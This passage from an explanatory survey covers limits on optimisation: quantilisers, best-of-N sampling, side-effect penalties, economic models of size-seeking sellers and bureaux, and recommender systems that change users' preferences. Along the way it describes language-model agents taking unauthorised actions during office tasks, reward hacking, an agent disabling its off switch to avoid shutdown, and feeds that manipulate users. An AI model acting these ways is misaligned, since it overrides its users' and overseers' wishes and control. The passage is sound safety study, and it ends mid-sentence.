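3. Keep the best actions that together make up a fraction q of the total probability.
4. Choose among them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it chooses the best action that the base distribution allows.

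Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out why this limits harm. Within the top fraction, the agent chooses an action with probability D(a)/q, except that an action on the boundary may get less. It never chooses the others. Every action's new probability Q(a) is therefore at most D(a)/q. Let h(a) be the harm that the utility function overlooks, and assume that it is never negative. Then

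Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × h(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. Designers don't need to know which actions are harmful, as long as the base distribution is safe on average. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

Suppose a human manager would be equally likely to choose any of 1,000 factory plans. The least productive makes 1,000 clips, the next 2,000, and so on up to a million. The most productive plan also pollutes the town's water and does $1 million of damage, while the others do none.

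| Rule | Average output | Chance of polluting the water | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 500,500 clips | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 950,500 clips | 1 in 100 | $10,000 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 995,500 clips | 1 in 10 | $100,000 |
| Maximiser | 1,000,000 clips | Certain | $1,000,000 |

Cutting q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises output by less than 5 per cent but multiplies the expected damage by ten. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that designers could keep adjusting the risk setting for better performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. It also asks where a trusted distribution would come from.

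That question matters because random choice alone gives little protection. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilisers in its analysis of power-seeking. The machine in the earlier example could end up switched off or making clips, staples or pins. If the base distribution gives these four outcomes equal probability and the machine picks at random from the best two, it ends up switched off only a quarter of the time, averaged over goals, the same as a maximiser. A quantiliser is less likely than a maximiser to seize resources only if seizures are rare in its base distribution.

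The guarantee also weakens when an agent makes many decisions. If it uses q = 0.1 for each of ten decisions, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. The agent could build a very unusual plan from steps that each look fairly ordinary. Applying the rule once to whole plans avoids this, but requires a trusted distribution over whole plans.

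The assumption that overlooked effects are never good can also be wrong. Suppose half the manager's plans do $100 of unmeasured good and the other half do $100 of damage. The average harm is zero, so a limit of ten times the average is also zero, but the most productive tenth could all be damaging plans. Carey extends the guarantee to cases where the hidden benefits have a known limit and shows that it fails when they have no limit.

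MIRI suggests that a quantiliser could avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* points out that the quantiliser still has no particular reason to preserve its own rule when it improves itself or builds a successor.

Carey's experiments gave mixed results. He trained agents on three games in which the measured reward differed from the real aim. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to travel forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and the agent that maximised this reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers did better than maximisers in all three games, but they did substantially better than imitation of human players only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only case in which the theoretical guarantee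 applied.

Engineers use a related method with language models called *best-of-N sampling*, in which the model produces N answers and a scoring system picks the one with the highest score. An answer can be picked only if the model produces it, so its probability is at most N times what it was before. The same bound on harm follows, with N in place of 1/q. In practice, stronger selection can first improve the true quality of the answers and then reduce it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of such methods.

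*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a softer version on models that turn images and instructions into actions. This version chooses randomly among 75 candidates, favouring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. The better settings raised the rate of safe completion by about eight or nine percentage points, from 43.8 per cent without selection. Very soft selection lost most of that gain, and no setting was best on both safety and task performance for every kind of scoring error.

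Marklund and colleagues prove a related result for agents that stay close to a base policy. Even a crude proxy can then improve on that policy, if the proxy is suitable and designers choose the right amount of constraint. But a constrained agent also achieves less of what people want, and the theorem does not specify how much constraint is right.

### Penalties on side effects

An agent can complete a limited task and still do things nobody asked for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 office tasks such as forwarding an email. In 15.2 per cent of all runs, and 12.8 per cent of those that achieved the goal, the model took an unauthorised action, such as replying to a customer and then also commenting on a linked internal ticket. More than half of the violations involved ambiguous requests, where the model guessed instead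 of asking. When the request was clear, 4.1 per cent of successful runs still included an unauthorised action. Overstepping while trying to help is different from a paperclip maximiser seizing resources, but in both cases the stated goal leaves out things people care about.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, which penalises side effects without needing a list of them. The designer gives the agent several auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the largest discounted reward that the agent could still obtain under auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

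R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The first term is the ordinary reward. The second is a penalty based on how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve other things, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and λ is 0.6.

- Making clips from purchased wire earns a reward of 1 and lowers one of the three values to 9. The penalty is 0.6 × 1/30 = 0.02, which leaves 0.98.
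- Seizing all the wire in town earns a reward of 3 and raises all three values to 70. The penalty is 0.6 × 180/30 = 3.6, which leaves −0.6.

The agent buys its wire. Seizing it would increase the agent's ability to achieve almost any goal, which is how the earlier theorems define power. AUP penalises gains in this ability as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, an agent about to be shut down could escape without a penalty, because escaping increases what it can achieve.

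At every step, AUP compares the agent's action with doing nothing, because other baselines create odd incentives. An agent that had to keep the world as it was at the start would incur a penalty when the hands of a clock moved. An agent compared with a world in which it had never acted might rescue a vase from disposal, collect its reward and then throw the vase away to cancel the penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that side-effect methods use baselines to measure impact, not to judge performance. AUP can therefore discourage large improvements as well as large harms.

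In small grid worlds, five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached its goal. Reaching it would have ended the episode, which would have reduced every auxiliary value to zero and made the penalty larger than the reward.

The basic version of AUP failed a test in which the agent would be shut down unless it disabled an off switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives one unit of reward for every step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The measured difference is only 1, even though disabling the switch prevents the shutdown. Turner and colleagues suggest comparing longer sequences of actions, but the agent then needs a model that predicts their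 effects. A campaign to win over the factory's operators could escape the basic penalty in the same way, because beginning today makes little difference to what the agent can achieve if it could just as well begin tomorrow.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which harm a team that isn't present. Penalising harmful favours cut their share from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent in cases designed to tempt the agents. It also reduced the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, so part of the reduction in harm came from agents helping each other less.

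*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) addresses three weaknesses of AUP. AUP requires the agent to calculate optimal values for every auxiliary goal, gives designers no principled way to choose λ, and does not guarantee any particular rate of violations. Overman and Bayati replace the auxiliary values with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models. They also raise λ after each violation and lower it after each safe action, which keeps the long-run rate of violations close to a chosen target.

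They tested the method on a text game that rewards unethical choices. Without a penalty, the agent committed avoidable violations in 21.5 per cent of steps and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15 per cent, violations fell to 12.7 per cent and the reward was about the same, at 55.5. With a target of 5 per cent, violations fell to 6.2 per cent, but the reward dropped to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 that the agent earned by always taking the safest action.

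Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The penalty increases only after a violation, so the increase could come too late to stop an agent that can seize control in a single step.

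## Pricing and advertising under profit and output goals

A paperclip maker that cannot take wire, land or electricity has to buy them with money from people who are free to refuse its clips. Its goal affects what price it charges, how much it advertises and how many clips it makes. Economists usually model a seller as a *profit-maximising firm*, which chooses all three to make revenue minus cost as large as possible. A seller with a different goal makes different choices, even in the same market.

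### One market and three goals

Suppose a single seller supplies a town with crates of paperclips, which cost $30 each to make. If it charges p dollars a crate and spends A dollars on advertising, it sells

q = 90 − p + √A

Raising the price by a dollar loses one sale. Advertising adds sales at a falling rate. The first $100 of advertising sells ten extra crates, and selling ten more costs a further $300.

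The seller can gain one more sale in two ways. It can cut the price by $1, which loses $1 on each of the q crates it sells, or q dollars in all. It can also advertise more, which costs about 2√A dollars for one extra sale. If one way costs less than the other, the seller should shift towards it, so the cheapest mix has q = 2√A. Advertising then comes to q²/4 and the price to 90 − q/2. After paying for advertising, the seller has this much left:

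(90 − q/2) × q − q²/4 = 90q − ¾q²

Making the crates it sells costs 30q. How many it should sell depends on its goal.

- A **profit maximiser** wants 60q − ¾q² to be as large as possible. One more crate adds about 60 − 1.5q to profit, which falls to zero at q = 40. The firm charges $70, spends $400 on advertising, sells 40 crates and earns $1,200.
- A **volume seller** wants to sell as many crates as it can without making a loss. Its profit, 60q − ¾q², is back down to zero at q = 80. It charges $50, spends $1,600 on advertising and sells 80 crates.
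- An **output maximiser** values crates made, sold or not, and treats money only as a means to make more. It wants the largest possible sum left after advertising, and 90q − ¾q² peaks at q = 60. It charges $60, spends $900 on advertising and has $2,700 left, which pays for 90 crates. It sells 60 and stores 30.

The volume seller keeps selling past 40 crates because the profit on earlier crates can cover the losses on later ones. Its last crate costs about $59 more than it brings in.

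The output maximiser ignores the cost of production when it sets its price. A crate in a customer's office and a crate in the warehouse are worth the same to it, so it sells crates only to pay for making more. It could sell everything it makes by cutting the price or advertising more, but that would reduce its output from 90 crates to 80. If someone gave it $900, it would make 30 more crates and leave its price and advertising alone, whereas the volume seller would use the gift to attract more buyers. Once it earned most of its money on the stock market, as the AI does in *Universal Paperclips*, losing every customer would barely reduce its output.

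These results assume that the agent spends all its money at once. If instead whatever it saves doubles by next year, making a crate now uses $30 that could have made two crates later, so the agent stops stockpiling and makes only what it sells. Each sale then means one more crate now and two fewer later, a net loss of one later crate, which is worth $15 of today's money. Using $15 as the unit cost in the same calculation gives a price of $65 and sales of 50. If savings grew tenfold, the price would be $69 and sales 42, almost the same as the profit maximiser's $70 and 40. An output maximiser that is still growing can therefore look like an ordinary firm. The difference becomes obvious only when it stops investing and starts making clips that nobody has ordered.

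### The Dorfman–Steiner rule

Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, traces the theory of optimal advertising to the work of Robert Dorfman and Peter Steiner in 1954. Their rule for how much to advertise is

advertising / revenue = advertising elasticity / price elasticity

An elasticity is the percentage by which sales change when advertising or price changes by 1 per cent, ignoring the minus sign for price. At the price and advertising level the profit maximiser chooses, the elasticities are 0.25 for advertising and 1.75 for price. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of revenue the firm should spend on advertising, which is one seventh, or $400 of its $2,800.

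Economists normally derive the rule for a profit maximiser, but the other two agents also follow it, because it requires only that a seller gain its sales in the cheapest way. The output maximiser spends 25 per cent of its revenue on advertising and the volume seller 40 per cent. The three agents want different numbers of sales, so they lower the price by different amounts. The price elasticity is 1.75 for the profit maximiser, 1 for the output maximiser and 0.625 for the volume seller. A profit maximiser never keeps its price at a level where the elasticity is below 1, because raising the price would increase revenue and reduce costs. So if a seller with one product keeps its price that low, it probably wants something other than this year's profit.

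### Firms and agencies that pursue size

In the 1950s the economist William Baumol questioned whether large firms maximise profit. *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)* (Chirat, 2020) traces his alternative to letters he exchanged with the Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith. Galbraith complained that Baumol's draft contradicted itself, because in it firms put sales first when they set prices but profit first when they invested. Baumol replied with a compromise in which the firm maximises the value of its sales as long as profit stays above some minimum. He thought that a firm with falling sales would lose customers, retailers and lenders. He also pointed out that managers, not owners, run large corporations, and that managers' pay depends more directly on the company's size than on its profit.

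Baumol used "sales" to mean revenue, not the number of units. In the paperclip market, a seller that maximised revenue and only had to break even would charge about $83, spend about $3,500 on advertising and sell 66 crates. That is the highest price and by far the largest advertising budget of the four sellers. Advertising brings in buyers without reducing the revenue from each sale, as a price cut would. The revenue maximiser spends 64 per cent of its revenue on advertising, although the Dorfman–Steiner rule would give only 36 per cent at the same elasticities. An agent maximising revenue would therefore put more effort into persuasion than one maximising the number of paperclips.

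The goal also affects who bears a rise in fixed costs. Suppose the town charges the seller a flat fee of $900. The profit maximiser still does best at $70, because the fee is the same whatever it does. The volume seller has no profit to pay the fee from, so it raises its price from $50 to $60 and its sales fall from 80 crates to 60. Baumol expected large firms with few rivals to pass on overhead costs in this way, since they had "a reserve of unclaimed profits" to draw on. The output maximiser keeps its price at $60 and makes 30 fewer crates.

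In 1962 Baumol changed the firm's assumed goal from maximising revenue to maximising revenue growth. Profit had limited what the firm could do, but now it became what he called an "instrumental variable", because the firm needed it to grow. Money is likewise a means of growth for an output maximiser that reinvests.

*Mechanism Design for Value Maximizers* (Wilkens, Cavallo and colleagues, 2018) gives a more general model of agents that treat money as a constraint. A simple value maximiser chooses the outcome it values most among those that cost no more than they are worth to it, and considers price only to break ties. It would pay $999 for something worth $1,000 rather than accept something worth $999 for free. Wilkens and colleagues admit that this is implausible in extreme cases, but they show that an auction often cannot distinguish such an agent from one with more moderate preferences.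 Their main examples are online advertisers, who often buy as many clicks as they can while keeping the average cost below a target, whereas a profit maximiser would look at the cost of the last click. The volume seller acts like these advertisers when it uses profits from some sales to cover losses on others.

Wilkens and colleagues also cite Amazon, whose profit margin averaged 2.21 per cent over ten years, compared with 24.16 per cent for Google. They explain Amazon's low margins by the long-term value of reinvesting. A patient profit maximiser would reinvest too, so low margins are weak evidence about a company's final goal.

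A government agency can try to grow without selling anything to the public. Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, modelled a bureau whose head wants the largest possible budget. He argued that salary, reputation, power and patronage all rise with the budget, and that even an official who wants to serve the public needs money to do it. The bureau offers its sponsor a whole programme for a total sum, so the sponsor can only accept or reject the entire offer.

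In Niskanen's numerical example, the first unit of the service is worth about 200 to the public and each further unit is worth 1 less. Q units are worth a total of 200Q − Q²/2, which is the largest budget the bureau can obtain. Producing them costs 75Q + Q²/4. The two totals are equal at Q = 166.7, where the bureau spends its entire budget and leaves the public with no net benefit. The last unit is worth 33 but costs 158 to produce. A monopoly with the same costs would produce 50 units and a competitive industry 100.

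A bureau also has a strong reason to promote its service. If every unit became worth 10 more to the public, a competitive industry would produce 8 more units and the bureau 13.3 more. Niskanen expected officials to spend much of their time on promotion, including claims that a public "need" or military "requirement" must be met regardless of cost.

Niskanen later revised the objective. In *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, as the online notes *Niskanen bureaucrats and politicians* summarise it, officials pursue the discretionary budget, the amount left after the bureau has paid for its output. In the earlier example, officials with this goal produce 83.3 units, half as many as under the original objective. The volume seller likewise sells twice as much as the profit maximiser. In both cases, the agent seeking size expands until it has used up the surplus that the other would keep.

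The managers in Baumol's model and the officials in Niskanen's want large organisations because size brings them pay and influence. They would presumably stop expanding if it no longer did. An output maximiser wants output itself, so changing its pay would not change its goal.

### Whether sellers create the wants they serve

All of these sellers can gain from advertising, but the demand formula does not show whether advertising helps the people who respond to it. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, argued that modern production creates many of the wants it satisfies. This can happen passively, when people want what they see their neighbours have, or deliberately, when producers advertise. Galbraith concluded that nobody can justify more production by citing wants that production created. He compared economists who make this argument to a humanitarian who raises money for hospital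 beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is running people over to keep the beds full.

He also thought the need for advertising showed how weak the wants were, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. A richer society might therefore produce more without being better off, because it would also have more wants to satisfy.

Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 with *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, which DiLorenzo (2025) reprints in *Hayek for the 21st Century*. He agreed that people learn most of their wants from others, and suggested that only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. But he denied that this makes learned wants unimportant. Nobody wanted to read Jane Austen before there were novels, and schools teach children to enjoy literature. He argued that if wants that depend on production had no value, literature would have none either.

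Hayek's example refutes any general rule that created wants do not count, but it is a weaker answer to Galbraith's example of a doctor who causes an injury and then treats it. A novel can give a reader a pleasure she did not miss before. An advertisement might make her ashamed of her old coat and then sell her a new one, which only restores her earlier contentment. The producer creates both wants, so we cannot tell from a want's origin whether satisfying it leaves the person better off.

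Hayek's second argument was that no producer can "determine" what consumers want. Each producer tries to, but the result also depends on its rivals and many other influences, and consumers still choose among the competing offers. Even someone who heard from only one producer would be influenced more by other people's example. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer really could decide what people wanted.

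This concession matters for a powerful optimiser because Hayek's reasons for confidence are facts about ordinary markets. An agent that bought out its competitors would remove one of those reasons. Other people's example is not a reliable protection either, since an agent could persuade a few popular customers and let the rest copy them. But an agent with one product among thousands and no special skill at persuasion would be in the position Hayek described.

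Advertising may weaken the competition Hayek relied on. As Bagwell recounts, the economist Braithwaite argued in 1928 that established brands gain a reputation that newcomers can match only by spending even more. Comanor and Wilson later found that profits were higher in consumer-goods industries that advertised more heavily. But high profits can also lead firms to advertise, and Telser found little evidence that advertising reduces competition. Bagwell concludes that no single view of advertising is valid in all settings.

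### Three views of the same sale

Bagwell distinguishes three views of why people respond to advertising. On the *persuasive view*, it changes their tastes. On the *informative view*, it tells them about products, prices and quality. On the *complementary view*, which Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy developed, people's underlying tastes stay the same, and they value the advertising itself alongside the product. For example, someone who has always cared about prestige may get more of it from a watch that everyone has seen advertised. Becker and Murphy can then treat advertising like any other good and ask whether the market supplies too much or too little of it.

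These views can lead to opposite judgements about the same sale. Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they do pay. Economists who hold the complementary view calculate it from demand after advertising. Braithwaite used demand before advertising, which she took to reflect people's true preferences. She proved that, by this measure, a monopolist's advertising can benefit consumers only if the price falls.

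In the paperclip market, all three sellers charge more when they can advertise.

| Seller | Price without and with advertising | Surplus without advertising | Surplus with advertising, by original demand | Surplus with advertising, by new demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maximiser | $60, $70 | $450 | $0 | $800 |
| Output maximiser | $45, $60 | $1,012.50 | $0 | $1,800 |
| Volume seller | $30, $50 | $1,800 | $0 | $3,200 |

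In the profit maximiser's case, the surplus measured by the original demand is zero because the first 20 buyers, who value a crate at more than $70, gain $200 between them, and the next 20, who value it at less than $70, lose $200. The zeros depend on this particular demand formula, but by Braithwaite's result the surplus had to fall in all three rows. Measured by the new demand, it rises in all three. Sales records cannot be used to tell which column is right, since the same 40 people buy at the same price either way.

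The volume seller would sell at cost if it could not advertise, but with advertising it charges customers $20 more per crate to pay for the campaign that persuades them to buy.

### Choosing how far to persuade each buyer

Dai and Koh (2024), in *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, model an advertiser that can choose exactly how much to raise each person's willingness to pay, whereas an ordinary campaign shifts demand by roughly the same amount for everyone. Each consumer buys at most one unit. The advertiser, which may be the seller or a platform, faces a cost that rises ever more steeply the more it raises a consumer's willingness to pay. The seller, a monopolist, then sets a single price for everyone.

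Dai and Koh measure welfare by two standards. *Ex-ante* surplus is the original valuation minus the price, x − p, which treats advertising as manipulation. By this standard, a consumer who would have paid at most $5 and was persuaded to pay $8 has lost $3. *Ex-post* surplus is the new valuation minus the price, y − p, which treats advertising as a complementary good in Becker and Murphy's sense. Ex-post surplus is never negative, because nobody buys at a price above her new valuation.

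The main theorem for the ex-ante standard describes the best advertising plan for a designer who dislikes wasting money and cares about profit, consumer surplus or a mixture of the two. The designer advertises only to consumers whose willingness to pay is between a lower cut-off and a target price p\*, and raises it to exactly p\*.

The proof rules out every other use of the budget. Raising someone's valuation achieves nothing if it stays below the price p\*, because she still doesn't buy. Raising it above p\* uses more of the budget without gaining another sale, and it tempts the monopolist to charge more. People who would have paid p\* anyway need no persuading. Among the rest, those closest to the price take the least effort to persuade, so the designer starts with them and then moves to people with lower valuations.

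A designer who wants profit sets the cut-off where persuading one more person would cost as much as the price that person pays. Dai and Koh illustrate this with valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, no production cost, and a persuasion cost of 2(y − x)². The prices in this table are theirs, and the other figures follow from their formulas.

| Advertising | Price | Share of people who buy | Profit | Ex-ante surplus | Ex-post surplus |
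|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Same for everyone | 0.57 | 57% | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Targeted | 0.82 | 82% | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.02 |

Targeting doubles the profit the seller would earn without advertising. The seller normally has to choose between a high price and many buyers, but targeting gives it both by persuading the people whom the high price would have driven away. Consumers do worse than without advertising, whether judged by their original valuations or their new ones. Those who would have bought anyway pay more, and the others get no surplus even by their new valuations, because the advertiser raises those only to the price.

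Because production is free in this example, profit equals revenue minus advertising. The output maximiser in the paperclip market maximises the same quantity, so it would choose the same plan as the firm.

The same technique can also benefit consumers. A designer maximising ex-ante surplus, less the cost of advertising, would persuade people with low valuations to buy at a price of about 0.27. The extra sales make this low price worthwhile for the monopolist, and total consumer surplus roughly doubles to 0.25. But the people persuaded would have been better off not buying, so everyone else gets the lower price at their expense. Dai and Koh show that this is unavoidable in consumer-optimal plans of this kind. A designer using the ex-post standard may also raise the valuations of people who were going to buy anyway, since they then enjoy the product more. A second theorem bounds how far the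 designer can raise valuations before the monopolist responds with a higher price.

Neither standard depends on whether people would endorse the change in what they want, the test that separates preference manipulation from ordinary influence. The ex-ante standard does not count the pleasure a pupil gets from novels after a good teacher has changed her tastes. The ex-post standard counts any new craving as a benefit if the price of the product that satisfies it is low enough. Both also compare only two moments, so they leave out the effects of a system that keeps altering preferences.

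The model assumes that the designer knows everyone's valuation and can change it by any amount, which no advertiser can do today. Dai and Koh cite experiments in which language models were more persuasive than people paid to persuade. In their example, halving the cost of persuasion would raise the seller's best price from 0.82 to 1, and everyone would buy, though only the keenest customer would originally have paid that much.

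## Models of an agent that changes what people want

Dai and Koh's advertiser sets out to change what people will pay. A machine given a different goal, such as getting clicks, can also have an incentive to change people's preferences. Researchers have studied this mainly in recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or articles a user sees next. The same reasoning applies to an agent that sells paperclips, because its sales also depend on what people want.

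### Clicks, opinions and causal diagrams

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the problem in a 2019 discussion of social media. Some feeds use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward. If the reward is clicks, the system can earn more by finding posts that suit the user or by changing the user. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) quotes Russell's remark that such a system "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable".

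Nobody has to program the system to do this. Suppose an alarming post early in a session makes a user anxious, and the user then clicks on ten more alarming posts because of it. A learning algorithm that takes the whole session into account gives the early post part of the credit for the later clicks, so it shows such posts more often, even without any concept of anxiety. Changes other than greater predictability can also make a user more rewarding. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that a feed may have more content for some tastes than for others, and that strong tastes can produce more engagement than mild ones.

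A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of such a situation. Its nodes stand for the agent's decisions, the variables in its environment and the utilities it maximises, and its arrows run from causes to effects. In the feed's diagram, one arrow runs from the choice of posts to the user's opinions, and another from the opinions to clicks. Roughly, an agent has a *control incentive* on a variable if its decision can affect its utility through that variable. A chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but it has no control incentive on resignation if none of its moves can cause this.

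Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to a utility. The feed's diagram has such a chain through opinions. A paperclip seller's diagram has one too, since advertising affects tastes and tastes affect sales. The theorem shows only that the incentive is possible. The incentive's strength depends on how much posts change opinions and how much opinions change clicks.

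Designers cannot easily remove opinions from the diagram. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes two hypothetical students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because friends appear in the photographs. Their click histories are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about the federal government. An accurate diagram therefore needs a variable for users' interests, which the system never observes directly but can change through its recommendations.

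### A person whose standards change

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has one fixed reward function, so it cannot represent a person who judges the same event differently after a change of mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends it to a *dynamic-reward MDP*, or DR-MDP, by adding the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the AI takes action a in world state s, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which represents how a person in that state evaluates a step, so an action can change both the world and how the person evaluates it.

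In their main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. How Bob evaluates the system's actions depends on his outlook at the time.

| Bob's outlook | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

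Suppose the AI maximises *real-time reward*, the sum of the scores Bob gives each step according to his outlook at the time. The first act of influence scores −100 because the original Bob hates it, and every later one scores +100. Over H steps, always influencing him earns 100H − 200, compared with 10H for never influencing him.

| Number of steps | Never influence | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
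| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy always influences Bob. A feed that maximises clicks over time has much the same objective, because each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment.

The numbers would show that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if the scores of the two Bobs measured the same thing and could be added together. The total also depends on how each Bob reports his feelings. Over ten steps, the original Bob could protect himself by scoring the first act of influence at −1,000, which would reduce the total from influencing him to −100. The converted Bob could then score each later act at 200 and raise the total back to 800. Carroll and colleagues see no obvious way to end this contest.

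Even if the state of an ordinary MDP includes Bob's outlook, the designer still has to decide which outlook to use when evaluating each step.

### Starting preferences and lock-in

An obvious alternative is *initial reward*, which evaluates every step by the person's initial outlook. In the original example, the AI then leaves Bob alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he happens to recover, the AI converts him again, against his wishes at that point. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because the AI has kept him in a state where he gives the same answer.

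A similar problem could arise when developers learn a person's preferences and then train a system on those preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a client who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

An AI that optimises for initial reward, which counts only the preferences a person starts with, can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. The AI pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now rates each step at −10. The change in his preferences is a side effect of making him a poet, not the AI's goal.

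### The effect of looking further ahead

Bob's case suggests that a short horizon would make an AI safer. Influence often lowers reward at first and raises it repeatedly later, so an agent that looks only a few steps ahead may never make up the early loss. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person who has two possible outlooks and cannot return to the first after adopting the second. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, an agent maximising real-time reward will cause the change once its horizon is long enough. A short horizon can also rule out influence that takes many steps to achieve.

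But some kinds of influence benefit an agent that looks only one step ahead. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A system with a longer horizon can detect that loss and avoid clickbait, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A longer horizon can therefore remove one kind of influence and make another worthwhile.

### Eight objectives compared

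Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose actions can change the person it serves. Each objective either rewards influence that seems objectionable in at least one example or can leave the AI with little to do.

| Objective | Which evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's own at each step | Converts Bob if the horizon is longer than two steps |
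| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob even with a one-step horizon, because only the converted Bob's evaluation counts |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in early preferences and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | The one the person would have had without the AI | Makes Derek a poet and gives up on improving preferences beyond their natural course |
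| Constrained real-time reward | The person's own at each step, provided the AI leaves the natural course of preferences unchanged | Allows only inaction in most of the examples |
| Myopic reward | The person's present one, for one step only | Serves clickbait and cannot plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | Requires the designers to choose, and can still make Derek a poet |
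| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD, the most cautious proposal, sets two conditions. First, the AI's policy must be at least as good as inaction by the standards of every outlook the person could reach. Second, no other policy that passes this test may be better by one outlook's standards and at least as good by all the others'. In Bob's case, any conspiracy theory lowers the original Bob's score, so the AI does nothing. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) expect the rule to lead to inaction in many real situations too.

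In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores the nudge at −100 when tired and +100 when energised, the same numbers as in Bob's case. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories, but a formula that uses only the structure of the problem must give the same answer in both cases.

The formula might do better with more information, such as whether the tired Diana wishes she were someone who exercised. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent such wishes only indirectly. They also chose plausible numbers for their examples rather than measuring them. The examples prove that each objective can go wrong, but not how often it would.

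### Simulated recommender systems

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard learning algorithm would by itself discover this kind of influence, which they call *user tampering*. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

Their simulated feed recommends 30 posts to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. Its only inputs are how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked. It trains on five users with different tastes. The "strong left" user, for example, begins with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other sources. When the feed shows partisan users a post from the opposing side,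 their chance of clicking on posts from their own side tends to grow, up to a limit of 75 per cent. This does not happen to the centrist user.

Because of this effect, the feed can get more clicks overall by showing people posts they dislike. For the strong-left user, a right-wing post gets 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing one. Suppose eight right-wing posts are enough to raise the user's interest in left-wing posts to the limit. Showing those eight posts loses 2.4 expected clicks, but every left-wing post after them gets 0.35 more than before, so the feed makes up the loss within seven more recommendations.

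Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the feed with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. They chose a basic version that provably converges on the best policy. They then ran 10,000 test sessions with each user, and the feed treated the left-wing users as follows:

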